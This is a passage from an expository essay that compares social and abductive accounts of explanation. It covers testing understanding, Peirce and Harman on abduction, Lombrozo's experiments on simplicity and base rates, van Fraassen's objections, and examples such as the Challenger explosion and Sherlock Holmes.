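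A team of computer scientists analysed 398 recorded explanation dialogues of six types, noted which moves people made and in what order, and derived a protocol from them. They complained that earlier models were idealised, had no data behind them, and seemed to leave out cycles, in which the explainee comes back with another question. Arioua and Croitoru's system does let people return to earlier moves, but its rules come from theory, and recordings can show whether people actually behave that way. However, a record of what people usually do doesn't show which conversations leave the explainee with a better understanding.

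### Knowing that and knowing how

Understanding is hard to measure partly because there is more than one kind. Buschmeier and colleagues distinguish comprehension, roughly knowing that something is the case, from enabledness, knowing how to do something. Either can be shallow or deep. One of their examples is a short program that prints the song "99 bottles". It repeats the same few lines while a counter is above zero, lowering the counter by one each time.

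| | Shallow | Deep |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | Knowing that the lines repeat while the counter is above zero | Seeing that the repeated lines change the counter and so bring the repetition to an end, and noticing that the program will print "1 bottles" |
| Enabledness | Changing the program so that it starts at 77 | Rearranging the program so that it prints "1 bottle" |

A person can have more of one kind of understanding than the other. Native speakers of English know when to say "it is raining" and when to say "it rains", but many of them couldn't explain the difference. Buschmeier and colleagues think such cases are unusual, and that people generally need some comprehension to do anything complicated. Conversely, Bob might understand why his copies were one-sided and still be unable to find the menu that changes the default. Whether Arlene's explanation has succeeded then depends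 on whether he wanted to know the reason or to change the setting.

### When people only feel that they understand

Arioua and Croitoru's dialogue ends successfully when Bob says he understands, but he could be wrong. The philosopher J. D. Trout argued in 2002 that the feeling of understanding is a poor guide to whether an explanation is good. Walton cites him with approval and adds that confidence in one's own understanding can be highly misleading.

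In the same year, Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published experiments that support this. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips and flush toilets, and then to write out how some of these devices work. People rated their understanding lower after trying. Rozenblit and Keil called this the illusion of explanatory depth. They found little sign of it for procedures such as baking biscuits. People may therefore judge their enabledness better than their comprehension, at least for familiar tasks.

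Tutors have a similar problem when they ask "Do you understand?" Researchers compared students' replies to this kind of question with their achievement and found the replies very misleading. The quality of students' answers was the most reliable sign of what they had understood, while the quality of their own questions was only a marginal sign. This is a problem for any theory that relies on explainees to reveal gaps in their understanding by asking questions, because a student may need to understand a good deal before she can ask a useful one.

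Arioua and Croitoru mention the illusion of understanding but set it aside for simplicity. They assume that an explainee says he understands only when he is sure, and they don't let him take it back, but someone under the illusion may well be sure.

Walton's examination stage is a better answer. Arlene could ask Bob what would have happened if he had chosen two-sided copying and pressed start straight away. If he has understood her, he will say that the copies would have been two-sided. Her question is close to Hills's test of a new but similar case, and the result doesn't depend on how confident Bob feels. Trying to answer may also correct his confidence, as writing an explanation did for Rozenblit and Keil's participants.

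But the examination is only as good as its questions. Bob can pass by repeating what Arlene said unless she asks about a case she hasn't covered. Spoken questions are also better at testing comprehension than enabledness. A native speaker could fail an oral examination on "it is raining" after using the phrase correctly all her life. Bob could pass one on copier settings without being able to change them. To test enabledness, Arlene would have to hand him a stack of pages and watch him try to copy them.

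A more serious problem is that Arlene both sets the questions and judges the answers. Suppose she is wrong that the machine resets itself after a minute, and a colleague had cancelled Bob's choice while he was looking for his pages. Bob could then pass the examination by reasoning correctly from her mistake. Passing would show that he understood her explanation, but he would still misunderstand the fault.

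Bex and Walton use examination to test the explanation instead of the person who received it. If Bob remains unsatisfied, he can question Arlene further, argue against what she says and look for contradictions in her earlier answers. This would expose some bad explanations, but a false explanation can be consistent, and two people who share a false belief may never think to question it. To find out whether the copier resets itself, one of them would have to choose two-sided copying, leave the machine alone for a minute and look at the screen.

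## How does abductive inference choose an explanation, and why the simplest?

Arlene has to think of the possibility that the copier resets itself before she can test it. Charles Peirce, who coined the word "abduction", was mostly interested in this early stage of inquiry. In his scheme, Arlene would use abduction to form the hypothesis, then deduction to work out what else would have to be true, such as what the screen should show after a minute. Once enough of these consequences had been checked, she would use induction to judge the hypothesis.

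### Suspecting a hypothesis and accepting it

Peirce gave abduction this form:

1. Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be a matter of course.
3. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

In Bob's case, C is that he got one-sided copies after choosing two-sided copying, and A is that the machine had reset itself. This inference gives Arlene a reason to watch the screen for a minute, but not yet much reason to believe that the machine resets itself.

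Peirce also claimed that abduction is the only logical operation that introduces a new idea. Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that the schema can't do this, because A appears in its second line, so anyone using it must already have thought of A. Frankfurt then considered reading the schema as a filter that selects which of the hypotheses people have already thought of deserve testing. He rejected this too, because infinitely many hypotheses could account for any given fact and the filter would let them all through. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* suggests in reply that making a fact a matter of course might mean explaining it satisfactorily, which few hypotheses do. For example, the hypothesis that a gremlin prefers one-sided copies would account for Bob's pages but wouldn't explain them satisfactorily.

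Philosophers now mostly use "abduction" for a later stage than Peirce did, when people decide which hypothesis to believe. Some scholars therefore deny that Peirce's abduction is inference to the best explanation. Peirce's texts support them, since he left the assessment of hypotheses to deduction and induction and never mentioned a *best* explanation in his writings on abduction. The abductive account of explaining needs both stages, but most of the arguments and nearly all the experiments are about selecting a hypothesis rather than generating one.

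### Comparing a hypothesis with its rivals

Gilbert Harman described the selecting stage in 1965. In the passage quoted in The Information Philosopher's *Inference to the Best Explanation*, he says that one starts from the premise that a hypothesis would explain the evidence better than any other, and concludes that it is true. Several hypotheses might explain the evidence, so he required the reasoner to be able to reject the alternatives first. *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* raises the possibility that people typically can't reject them all, in which case they would lack the warrant Harman wanted.

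It can also be hard to tell which hypotheses are rivals. In *Competition for Evidential Support*, Harman called the principles for deciding this obscure and the problem unsolved. He pointed out that competing hypotheses need not contradict each other. For example, a changed setting and a worn roller could both affect the same copier, but once Arlene has found the changed setting, she has much less reason to suspect the roller.

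John and Susan Josephson include rival hypotheses in their schema for abductive inference. If a hypothesis would explain the data, and no other hypothesis explains them as well, then it is probably true. How confident someone should be in the hypothesis depends on how clearly it beats its rivals, how good it is in its own right, how reliable the data are, and how thorough the search for alternatives was. A doctor who has considered only a tumour is less justified in diagnosing one from an enlarged liver than a doctor who has also considered hepatitis and heart failure.

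### Lovely explanations and likely ones

These schemas leave open what makes one explanation better than another. Peter Lipton distinguished two meanings of "best". The likeliest explanation is the one most probably true given all the evidence. The loveliest is the one that would give the most understanding if true. It is very likely that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive power", but this explains almost nothing. A conspiracy theory can be lovely because it traces many odd events to one plot, and still be very unlikely.

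If "best" meant most likely, Harman's rule would amount to believing the most probable explanation, which is sensible but doesn't help anyone identify it. Lipton proposed that people use an explanation's "loveliness", or how illuminating they find it, as a guide to its "likeliness", or how probable it is. He then had to explain why illuminating explanations should be more likely to be true.

Simplicity is a good test of this proposal because philosophers usually count it among the features that make an explanation lovely, and in a small enough case we can separately calculate which explanation is likeliest.

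### An alien with two symptoms

The psychologist Tania Lombrozo devised a case of this kind in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation* (2007). She asked people to imagine being a doctor on the planet Zorg, which has 750 inhabitants. A patient called Treda has sore minttels and purple spots. Tritchet's syndrome (T) always causes both symptoms. Morad's disease (M) always causes sore minttels but never spots, and a Humel infection (H) always causes spots but never sore minttels. Nothing else is known to cause either symptom. Treda could have T, or M together with H. T is the simpler explanation because it needs one cause instead of two.

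To find the more likely explanation, the doctor needs to know each disease's base rate, meaning how common it is in the population. If the diseases are also independent, so that having one doesn't change an alien's chance of having another, the expected number of aliens with both M and H is 750 times the fraction who have M times the fraction who have H.

| | Aliens with T | Aliens with M | Aliens with H | Expected with both M and H | Likelier explanation |
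|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three rare | 50 | 50 | 50 | 750 × 1/15 × 1/15 ≈ 3.3 | T, by 15 to 1 |
| M and H common | 50 | 225 | 250 | 750 × 3/10 × 1/3 = 75 | M with H, by 1.5 to 1 |

The rates in the first row come from one of Lombrozo's experiments. Those in the second row are made up, but are close to the rates in another of her conditions.

This comparison is an application of Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. For two rival explanations, the rule can be written as:

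P(T | symptoms) / P(M and H | symptoms) = [P(symptoms | T) / P(symptoms | M and H)] × [P(T) / P(M and H)]

The second-to-last fraction compares the likelihoods, meaning how probable each explanation makes the evidence, and the last compares the prior probabilities. T guarantees both symptoms, and so do M and H together, so the likelihoods are equal and the priors alone determine which explanation is more probable. In the first row, the ratio of the priors is 1/15 divided by 1/225, which is 15.

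T is the more probable explanation in the first row, even without favoring it for being simple. Each additional independent cause multiplies the prior probability by another fraction, so if all the causes are equally common, one is always more probable than two. M with H can be more probable than T only if the product of their rates exceeds the rate of T. Simplicity is therefore a useful guide when the doctor knows nothing about the base rates or knows that they are similar, but it can mislead her when they are very different.

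T and the pair are rival explanations, but they can also both be true, since about five aliens in the second row would have all three diseases. If someone takes "T" to mean T alone and "M with H" to mean those two without T, the ratios become 14 to 1 for T in the first row and 3 to 1 for the pair in the second.

There are other arguments for simplicity. Isaac Newton thought simpler explanations more probable because nature is simple. Modern statisticians distrust complex hypotheses because these can fit accidental features of the data and then predict new data badly. Neither argument helps much with Treda, since the doctor already knows which diseases exist on Zorg and only has to decide which the patient has.

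### What people choose

In the first of four experiments, Lombrozo gave some students Treda's case without any base rates, and 96 per cent of them chose T over M with H. Other students compared two diseases that each caused both symptoms, and 92 per cent chose the more common one. So people care about both simplicity and probability. Of those who chose T, 17 per cent said it was simpler, while 39 per cent said that one disease was more likely than two. The second group was right if they were assuming that the three diseases were about equally common.

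The second experiment gave 144 students the base rates. Each student saw one of eight sets, ranging from 15 to 1 in favour of T to 10 to 1 in favour of the pair. Fewer students chose T as it became less probable, but many still chose it when the pair was more probable. The share choosing T was 94 per cent when T was 15 times as probable as the pair, 67 per cent when the pair was twice as probable as T, and 39 per cent when the pair was ten times as probable. In a separate problem, 69 per cent of the students calculated a joint probability correctly, but these students were not reliably better at choosing the likelier explanation.

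To measure the bias, Lombrozo assumed that the percentage of students who chose T showed how probable the group thought T was. On that assumption, the group gave the base rates roughly the right weight, but simplicity raised its prior probability for T, as if T were about four times more probable than it was. For example, when the pair was actually twice as probable as T, the group treated T as twice as probable as the pair, which matches the 67 per cent who chose T. This model describes the group, however, and a mixture of students who multiplied the rates and students who never thought of doing so might produce similar figures.

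In the third experiment, 108 students saw pictures of aliens who had taken a test for each disease. They saw 75 aliens per disease, a few at a time, without totals. They then explained Treda's symptoms and estimated how common each disease was. The true figure for T was about 7 per cent. When the pair was twice as probable as T, students who had chosen T estimated its frequency at 19 per cent on average, while the others estimated 8 per cent. When the pair was ten times as probable, the estimates were 29 and 10 per cent, although that difference alone could be due to chance. Their estimates for the other two diseases showed no such error. Students who chose an improbable explanation seem to have come to remember its cause as more common than it was.

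In the fourth experiment, telling students how often diseases occurred together largely removed the bias, while changing the wording of the question did much less. The pair was 1.5 times as probable as T. One group learned how many aliens had each combination of two diseases, including the 73 who had both M and H, so they did not have to multiply. Only 17 per cent of them chose T, compared with 61 per cent of those who had seen the same rates in the second experiment without the combined figures. Another group had no combined figures but was asked for the "most likely" explanation instead of the "most satisfying" one. In that group 46 per cent chose T, which is not reliably different from 61 per cent in such a small sample.

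This result matters for Lipton's distinction, because a student who finds T more satisfying while knowing that it is less probable hasn't made a mistake. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022), in *Simplicity as a Cue to Probability*, tested the two judgements separately. In each of two studies, 233 people rated explanations out of 100, some for how probable they were and others for how satisfying. In the first study, participants estimated the priors and likelihoods themselves, and simplicity added about 28 points to both kinds of rating beyond what their estimates could explain. In the second, the researchers supplied the priors and likelihoods, and simplicity added only 13 points to the probability ratings but still added 24 to the satisfaction ratings.

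People therefore seem to use simplicity partly as a substitute for a difficult calculation, as we would expect from Lipton's proposal. They also find simple explanations satisfying for some other reason, which still applies when the calculation becomes easier.

### Which causes count?

The simplest explanation may be the one with the fewest unexplained causes, rather than the fewest causes in total. Suppose Billy is tired and losing weight because he has insomnia and has lost his appetite. Someone adds that depression caused both the insomnia and the loss of appetite. The explanation now has three causes instead of two, so it is less simple by the measure used so far. But it leaves only one cause unexplained, the depression, instead of two.

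Pacer and Lombrozo (2017), in *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*, compared these two ways of counting. In their first experiment, one group learned about invented diseases arranged like Billy's conditions, without any base rates. They could choose a version in which one disease had caused the other two, or one in which those two had arisen independently. The first version had three causes but only one unexplained cause, and 83 per cent chose it. A second group learned about a chain in which one disease could cause a second disease, which caused the symptoms. Here both versions had one unexplained cause, and 44 per cent chose the longer one, close to an even split. Only 36 people's answers counted in this experiment, but a second one with 291 people supported the same conclusion. In that experiment, even after seeing how often the diseases occurred together, people favoured the version with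 fewer unexplained causes more than the frequencies warranted. When both versions had one unexplained cause, their choices followed the frequencies.

Lombrozo's results are compatible with either measure, because nothing explains T, M or H in Treda's case. When explanations include causes of causes, the number of unexplained causes seems to be the better measure of what people prefer.

In a third experiment, some participants chose an explanation before recalling how many aliens had each combination of diseases, while others recalled the numbers first. When the frequencies didn't favour the explanation with three causes, people who chose it distorted the frequencies more if they had made their choice before recalling them. Explaining therefore contributed to the error, and poor memory can't be the whole reason for the choice. In a fourth experiment, people liked a single root cause more when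 it reliably produced the other diseases. Pacer and Lombrozo suggest that such causes help people make predictions and decide where to intervene, and that they save effort in remembering and communicating.

About half the participants failed questions that checked whether they had read the instructions and understood which disease caused which, and the main results exclude them. The researchers found similar patterns when they relaxed these criteria, but the remaining participants were still a select group. Very few of them mentioned simplicity when explaining their choices.

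### Causes that are absent

People may prefer simple explanations partly because they ignore what an explanation rules out. In *Inside Ockham's Razor*, Vrantsidis and Lombrozo described old clocks that run slow and skip hours. Misplaced spring-plugs cause both problems, while worn gears cause a clock to run slow and a winding malfunction causes it to skip hours. Suppose each fault is present in 80 per cent of the clocks, independently of the others. The probability of misplaced spring-plugs is then 80 per cent, and the probability of both worn gears and a winding malfunction is 64 per cent, so the single fault seems more likely to anyone who ignores that each explanation rules out the other's faults.

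However, the simple explanation in the researchers' question was misplaced spring-plugs *without* worn gears or a winding malfunction. Healthy parts are rare in this collection, so the probability of that combination is only 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 3.2 per cent. The probability of the other two faults without misplaced spring-plugs is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 12.8 per cent, which is four times as high. Participants still judged the single fault more probable on average, even though the question stated which faults were absent.

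In a later study, the researchers replaced absences with alternative states. A machine that wasn't in high-power mode was in low-power mode, which used less electricity, whereas in the comparison condition it was simply not on. The preference reversed in the low-power condition, as the arithmetic requires. People may get away with ignoring absences because it does little harm when causes are rare. In the first row of Treda's table, ignoring them only changes the odds from 14 to 1 to 15 to 1.

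### When people prefer more causes

In other studies, people have preferred complex explanations. Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues found this in 2017 with everyday explanations. Lim and Oppenheimer reported in 2020 that people like an explanation to be about as complex as the thing it explains. These findings don't directly contradict the ones from Zorg, because several of these studies measured how complex an explanation seemed to people, not how many causes it assumed.

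Samuel Johnson and colleagues suggested in 2019 that people have two opposing tendencies. Their participants gave simple explanations higher priors, but thought complex explanations were more likely to produce the effect. They also preferred simplicity more strongly for physical events than for social ones. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo found that, in their own scenarios, participants instead thought simple explanations were more likely to produce the effect. They reproduced both results and traced the difference partly to what each scenario implied about whether the effects tend to occur together.

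An explanation with more causes can be the rational choice when a single cause would make the effect possible but not very probable. Lewis's car crash, with its icy road and bald tyre, can illustrate this with invented numbers. If one car in ten has a bald tyre, and on ice such a car crashes on 50 trips in every 1,000 while other cars crash on only 1, then among crashes on ice, cars with bald tyres outnumber the rest by more than five to one. Adding the tyre to the explanation lowers its prior probability by a factor of ten but raises the likelihood by a factor of fifty. The two tendencies that Johnson's group described are therefore each reasonable, but giving each its proper weight is difficult. Treda's symptoms were unusual because one disease already guaranteed them, so a second cause could not make them more probable.

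### The best of a bad lot

People can weigh all these considerations correctly and still choose a false explanation, because the true one may not be among the candidates. Bas van Fraassen raised this objection in 1989 against Harman's rule, which lets people infer that an explanation is true because it is the best they have. The rule is reliable only if the true explanation is usually among those people have thought of. Van Fraassen saw no reason to suppose that it is, so people may just be picking the best of a bad lot.

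Participants in the experiments avoid this danger because they learn that nothing else is known to cause the symptoms. In Pacer and Lombrozo's first experiment, they could have chosen an unknown cause, but nobody did.

Abductive inference can choose the wrong explanation when nobody has yet thought of the right one. In the nineteenth century, Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted. John Couch Adams and Urbain Leverrier each proposed an unseen planet as the best explanation, and astronomers soon found Neptune. Mercury also strayed slightly from its predicted orbit, and Leverrier again proposed an unseen planet. Astronomers named it Vulcan and looked for it for decades, but it doesn't exist. Einstein's general theory of relativity explained Mercury's orbit in 1915, but nobody had thought of that theory when Leverrier proposed Vulcan.

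The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) sets out several replies. One is to add "none of the above" to the list of candidate explanations, so that one of them must be true. But "none of the above" makes no definite predictions, so people can hardly rank it as an explanation and will seldom choose it, even when it is true.

Alan Musgrave and Lipton would accept the best explanation only if it is also good enough. Igor Douven and Patricia Mirabile found some evidence that people follow a rule like this, at least in some contexts. The rule would stop Arlene from settling for the gremlin. But nobody has a clear criterion for "good enough", and Vulcan would probably have met any reasonable criterion, since the same reasoning had just led to Neptune.

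Theo Kuipers replies by weakening the conclusion. If one hypothesis explains the evidence better than its rivals, people may infer only that it is closer to the truth than those rivals. This avoids van Fraassen's objection, but people often need to know more than that. For example, a doctor who knows only that a diagnosis of a tumour is closer to the truth than one of hepatitis doesn't know whether to operate.

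Others defend abduction by its track record. Each success, such as Neptune, is some evidence that the method works, just as each black raven is some evidence that all ravens are black. This defence avoids using abduction to justify itself, but failures must count too, and nobody has said how many would be too many. The record probably varies by subject. Technicians have seen most of the ways a photocopier can fail, so the true cause of Bob's one-sided pages is very likely on their list. Van Fraassen's objection is much stronger against explanations at the edge of science, where people have no comparable experience of the alternatives.

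### Does a good explanation add anything to Bayes' rule?

Bayes' rule has no term for how well a hypothesis explains the evidence. Van Fraassen argued that abduction is redundant if it gives the same probabilities as Bayes' rule, and that if it gives different ones, anyone who follows it can be led to accept bets that together guarantee they lose money.

Suppose that before examining a patient, a doctor thinks T would be 40 per cent probable if the patient had both symptoms. But her policy is to raise this to 60 per cent when she actually sees the symptoms, because a single disease explains them so well. A bookmaker who knows her policy can exploit it:

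1. Before the examination, he pays her 40p for a promise of £1 if the patient has T. They agree to cancel the deal if the patient doesn't have both symptoms. At 40 per cent, she thinks the price is fair.
2. If both symptoms appear, he sells her the same promise for 60p. At 60 per cent, she thinks this is fair too.

The two promises cancel out, so she has lost 20p whether or not the patient has T. With a small side bet on the symptoms, the bookmaker can make sure she also loses money if they don't appear. Philosophers call a set of bets like this a Dutch book.

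Patrick Maher and Brian Skyrms replied that a loss of this kind might be worth accepting if the policy has other benefits. Douven found one such benefit. On average, some rules that give extra weight to good explanations reach a high probability for the true hypothesis faster than Bayes' rule does. A doctor whose patient is getting worse by the hour might reasonably care more about speed than about losing bets to a hypothetical bookmaker. Douven also argues that the doctor's way of revising probabilities can't lose her money by itself, because the loss depends on how she decides which bets to take.

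Lipton saw no need to depart from Bayes' rule. The rule specifies how to combine priors and likelihoods but not where to get them, and he thought explanatory considerations could help supply them. People seem to have used simplicity this way in Lombrozo's second experiment, where it worked like a higher prior. But these participants already had the base rates, and multiplying those fully accounts for the pair requiring two diseases. Raising the prior of T for its simplicity as well is a mistake, because it counts the same consideration twice. Lipton's proposal is more plausible for the students in the first experiment, who had no base rates and needed some other basis for their priors.

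William Roche and Elliott Sober argued in 2013 that explanatory power is never evidence in its own right. If the doctor already knows how often aliens with these symptoms have T, learning that T would explain the symptoms gives her no reason to change the figure. Kevin McCain and Ted Poston accepted that the figure may stay the same but replied that it can become more resilient, meaning that new evidence would shift it less. This makes explanation useful for judging how firmly to hold a belief, even when it doesn't make the belief more probable.

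People's judgements don't follow Bayes' rule exactly. Douven and Jonah Schupbach showed participants balls drawn from one of two urns with different mixtures of colours, and asked which urn the balls came from. The probabilities participants gave depended partly on how well they thought each urn explained the draws. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, those who gave more weight to explanation tended to be more accurate. In the Zorg case, preferring the simpler explanation made people less accurate when the pair of diseases was more probable. The results are compatible because an urn explains the draws well when it makes them probable, which is evidence about where the balls came from. T was attractive because it was a single disease, but the base rates already reflected that.

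## Where do the two accounts judge an explanation differently?

Lombrozo's participants chose a diagnosis for a patient, Treda, but never had to tell Treda what it was. On the abductive account, they had explained the symptoms once they selected a hypothesis, but on the social account they hadn't yet explained anything because nobody had learned anything from them.

| | Social account | Abductive account |
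|---|---|---|
| What is unknown at the start, and to whom? | The explainee doesn't understand the explanandum, though the explainer normally does | The reasoner doesn't know the explanans, and perhaps nobody does |
| How many parties? | Two | One |
| What counts as success? | The explainee comes to understand | The reasoner selects the hypothesis that would best explain the evidence, and it is true |
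| What is simplicity for? | Telling the explainee no more than she needs | Judging which hypothesis is more likely to be true |
| When does the process end? | When the explainee understands, or the parties give up | When one hypothesis clearly beats its rivals, until new evidence turns up |
| How does it typically fail? | The explainee can't follow a true explanation, or already knows it | The reasoner accepts a false hypothesis, often because nobody thought of the true one |

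An explanation that mentions few causes is easy to confuse with one that assumes few causes. An explanation isn't more probable just because it mentions fewer causes. It may only be shorter, since a speaker can name one cause of an event that had five.

The two accounts also differ on how an explanation ends. Walton's dialogue system includes a rule that lets the parties stop for practical reasons, so an explainee who keeps asking can't prolong the conversation forever. An abductive conclusion is never final. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) points out that it is defeasible, meaning new evidence can overturn it even if the reasoning was sensible. If a laboratory finds on Tuesday that Treda has no Humel infection, Monday's diagnosis is wrong, but Monday's conversation is still over, and anyone who wants to correct what was said has to start a new one.

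### Doubt about the fact and doubt about the cause

In *Explaining in conversation*, Antaki and Leudar (1992) proposed rules for distinguishing arguments from causal explanations. For example, "The water is hot because the central heating is on" is an explanation to someone with her hand under the tap, but to someone who doubts that there is any hot water for a bath, it is an argument that there is.

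A third use of the same link between heating and water is abductive inference, in which a person feels the hot water and concludes that the heating must be on.

| Use | What people accept at the start | What is in question |
|---|---|---|
| Explaining | The water is hot, and the explainer knows that the heating is on | Why the water is hot |
| Arguing that the water is hot | The heating is on | Whether the water is hot |
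| Abduction | The water is hot | Whether the heating is on |

Walton's test, which he applied to cows digesting grass, checks only whether the explanandum is in doubt, so it separates the first row from the second but not from the third. When physiologists were still working out how cows digest grass, they accepted that cows do it but doubted each proposed mechanism. To identify abduction, one also has to check whether the explanans is in doubt.

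Bex and Walton classify abduction as a kind of argument. Its conclusion is the explanans (what does the explaining), and the explanandum (what is to be explained) is part of the evidence for it. They also warn that an explanation can look like a bad argument to someone who applies the wrong standard. For example, a bank manager asks Smith for a credit reference, and Smith offers his friend Jones. When the manager asks whether Jones is trustworthy, Smith vouches for him, which is circular and proves nothing.

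In another example, Allen argues that a town's old warehouses are architecturally valuable because they give the town its distinctive character. Beth agrees that they give the town its character but asks why, and Allen answers that it is because they are architecturally valuable. His reasoning is circular too, but the second step is harmless because Beth no longer needs proof of what it explains. Abduction has the same circular structure. The hot water is evidence that the heating is on, and the heating explains the hot water.

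What an explainee doubts can change during a conversation. They may accept that Challenger exploded but still doubt that the seals were to blame, so the explainer has to cite the engineers' testimony. According to Miller, Antaki and Leudar found that most statements people make in explanations back up claims in this way.

Philosophers still disagree about whether explanations differ from arguments. *A Plea For A Linguistic Distinction Between Explanation And Argument* (2014) cites McKeon, who thinks explanations should count as arguments, and Govier, who thinks that the two differ but that some explanations can serve as arguments in another context. McKeon's view fits abduction well, but it fits less well when Arlene tells Bob about a setting that he has no reason to doubt.

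### The faulty seal and the oxygen

Miller compares two explanations for the Challenger explosion, that a seal was faulty and that there was oxygen in the atmosphere. He treats the seal as only a likely cause and the oxygen as a known one, yet the seal is the better explanation to give. Hilton says this is because the explainer assumes the explainee already knows about the oxygen.

The case counts against the abductive account only if abduction means choosing the most certain statement. Harman's rule is for choosing between rival hypotheses, and the seal and the oxygen aren't rivals, so being sure of the oxygen wouldn't have given investigators less reason to suspect the seal. Oxygen also doesn't make the explosion a matter of course, since earlier shuttles took off through the same air and didn't explode. An investigator working alone would therefore have kept looking for another cause.

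The seal is also the better explanation under other theories that don't involve a listener. Hilton and Slugoski proposed in 1986 that people pick out the abnormal condition. When a train crashes on a bent rail, a lower speed or a lighter load might have prevented the crash, but people name the rail if trains normally travel safely at that speed and weight. Cheng and Novick's covariation approach gives a similar result, because oxygen doesn't vary from launch to launch.

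To separate the two accounts, one has to change the listener. Suppose a pupil already knows that hot gas from the seal reached the fuel tank, and asks why the fuel burned when fuel can't burn by itself. Oxygen is now the right answer, although the evidence about the accident is the same and so is the best hypothesis about what went wrong. (The shuttle carried liquid oxygen of its own, so the oxygen in the air may have mattered less than Miller's example assumes.)

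A change of question can also remove the seals from the answer. If someone asks why Challenger exploded on this launch and not on others, Hilton would mention the cold but not the weak seals, because he treats the seals as something the launches had in common. Engineers should still redesign the seals, because they helped cause the explosion. If the evidence had ruled out the fuel tank, they would have had no reason to redesign it. An answer can therefore leave out a proposed cause because it is irrelevant to the question or because it is probably false, and only the second is a reason to stop worrying about it.

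### What a colleague needs to hear

Suppose the doctor in the alien case has correctly inferred that Treda has both Morad's disease and a Humel infection, and a colleague already knows about the Morad's disease. The doctor needs to mention only the Humel infection. Slugoski and colleagues' participants did much the same when they explained the school fight.

H alone fails as a hypothesis about both symptoms, because a Humel infection never causes sore minttels. The doctor diagnosed two causes but mentioned only one, and the colleague can probably work this out. In *A Communication-First Account of Explanation*, a "pragmatic" listener learns from the speaker's choice of words as well as from their content. Such a listener could infer from the doctor's silence about M that the doctor agrees with that part of the diagnosis.

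A defender of the abductive account could also reach this answer. For the colleague, M already explains the sore minttels, so only the spots need explaining. Either H or Tritchet's syndrome (T) would cause them, and H is five times as common as T in the version where M and H are common. Abduction from what the colleague knows therefore favours H. But abduction doesn't give the doctor a reason to start from the colleague's knowledge instead of her own, and for that she needs an interest in what the colleague understands.

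The two accounts differ when the doctor wrongly assumes the colleague knows that Treda has M. The colleague will still be puzzled by the sore minttels. The diagnosis is as good as before on the abductive account, but on the social account the doctor hasn't explained the soreness to the colleague.

### A diagnosis that only its author can follow

Suppose a doctor reaches a correct diagnosis using a theory of alien blood chemistry that nobody else understands. Under Walton's conditions, the doctor has only attempted an explanation. Those conditions also require experts to use language that non-experts can follow. Walton accepts that success depends on the audience, so an explanation that satisfies a scientist's colleagues may fail with a jury. On the abductive account, the diagnosis can be complete without an audience.

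Edgington (1990), in *Explanation, Causation and Laws*, takes a position between these two. She writes that to explain something is to make it intelligible or "capable of being understood". The diagnosis could pass this test if other doctors could learn the theory, even though none has.

The lack of an audience also weakens the diagnosis as an inference. The Josephsons' schema calls for a thorough search for alternatives, and colleagues suggest alternatives and catch mistakes. The doctor in this example is right, but she has less reason to be sure than a doctor whose colleagues have checked the reasoning.

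### A false story that satisfies its hearer

Investigators eventually discarded the explanation that ice had punctured Challenger's skin, but someone who knew little about rockets could have been entirely satisfied with it. On the abductive account, that person would have accepted a false explanation, although the investigators may have reasoned well when they treated it as a candidate.

Whether an explanation succeeds on the social account depends on how one tests for understanding. The ice story passes in Arioua and Croitoru's system if the hearer says he understands. Walton also requires the explainer to understand more than the hearer, which may exclude the story, depending on whether understanding has to be true.

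The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Explanation* distinguishes a realist sense of "explanation", in which a true and explanatory theory gives insight into actual causes, from an epistemic sense, in which it only puts our experience in order. The ice story might put the experience of someone who had watched the launch on television in order, but it can't give insight into the actual causes. Supporters of the abductive account usually have the realist sense in mind, while the social account is compatible with either.

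A hearer's satisfaction also depends on who is speaking. Dodd and Bradshaw gave participants an account of a car accident that came either from a neutral bystander or from the driver. In Miller's summary, participants later recalled false assumptions in the bystander's account as facts, even if they had first observed the correct facts, but they didn't do this with the driver's account. A speaker with no obvious motive to mislead can therefore spread an honest mistake effectively.

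A partly false explanation can still teach people something. Miller describes a study in which Kulesza and colleagues explained a music service's song recommendations to its users. Some explanations contained errors, and others left out causes. Users learned most about how the service worked from explanations that were both correct and complete, but completeness helped more than correctness. However, complete explanations that contained errors reduced users' trust.

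### A detective who tells no one

In *The Adventure of the Dancing Men*, Sherlock Holmes works out that Watson has decided not to invest in a South African property. Watson has chalk on his hand from playing billiards, and he plays only with Thurston, who has offered him a share in the property. The offer is about to expire, but Watson's chequebook is locked in Holmes's drawer, and Watson hasn't asked for the key. The textbook *Inferring and Explaining* classifies this as inference to the best explanation, although Holmes calls it deduction.

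Edgington notes that either a body of information or a person who gives it can explain something. If Holmes had kept what he had inferred to himself, the information about Watson's decision would still explain why Watson hasn't asked for the key, but Holmes wouldn't have explained this to anyone. The philosopher Nickel cites Achinstein as an exception among theorists because Achinstein analyses explaining as a distinctive speech act. On that analysis, a silent Holmes hasn't explained anything, because he has performed no speech act.

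Miller, like Lewis, allows that a person might explain something to himself. This would let the social account include Holmes, but it fits badly with Walton's conditions, since Holmes can't have and lack the same understanding at the same time. His earlier self lacked it, but Holmes can't pass it back to him.

In the story Holmes does speak, and this changes the explanandum. He had reasoned from the clues to Watson's decision. Watson already knows his own decision and wonders how Holmes found out, so the clues are now the explanans. Holmes has to reverse his reasoning to answer a question that didn't arise while he was thinking.

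### Do probabilities matter?

Miller summarises one of his main findings as "Probabilities probably don't matter", though he adds that truth and likelihood are important. He claims that citing probabilities is less effective than citing causes, and that the most likely explanation isn't always the best one.

For the first claim, he imagines a student who asks why she got only 50 per cent in an exam. Hearing that most students got about 50 per cent won't satisfy her, because she wants to know the cause. In an example from the Josephsons, someone takes a ball from a bag that contains only red balls. The bag's contents explain why the person drew a red ball and not some other colour, but they don't explain why that ball is red, which may be because someone painted it.

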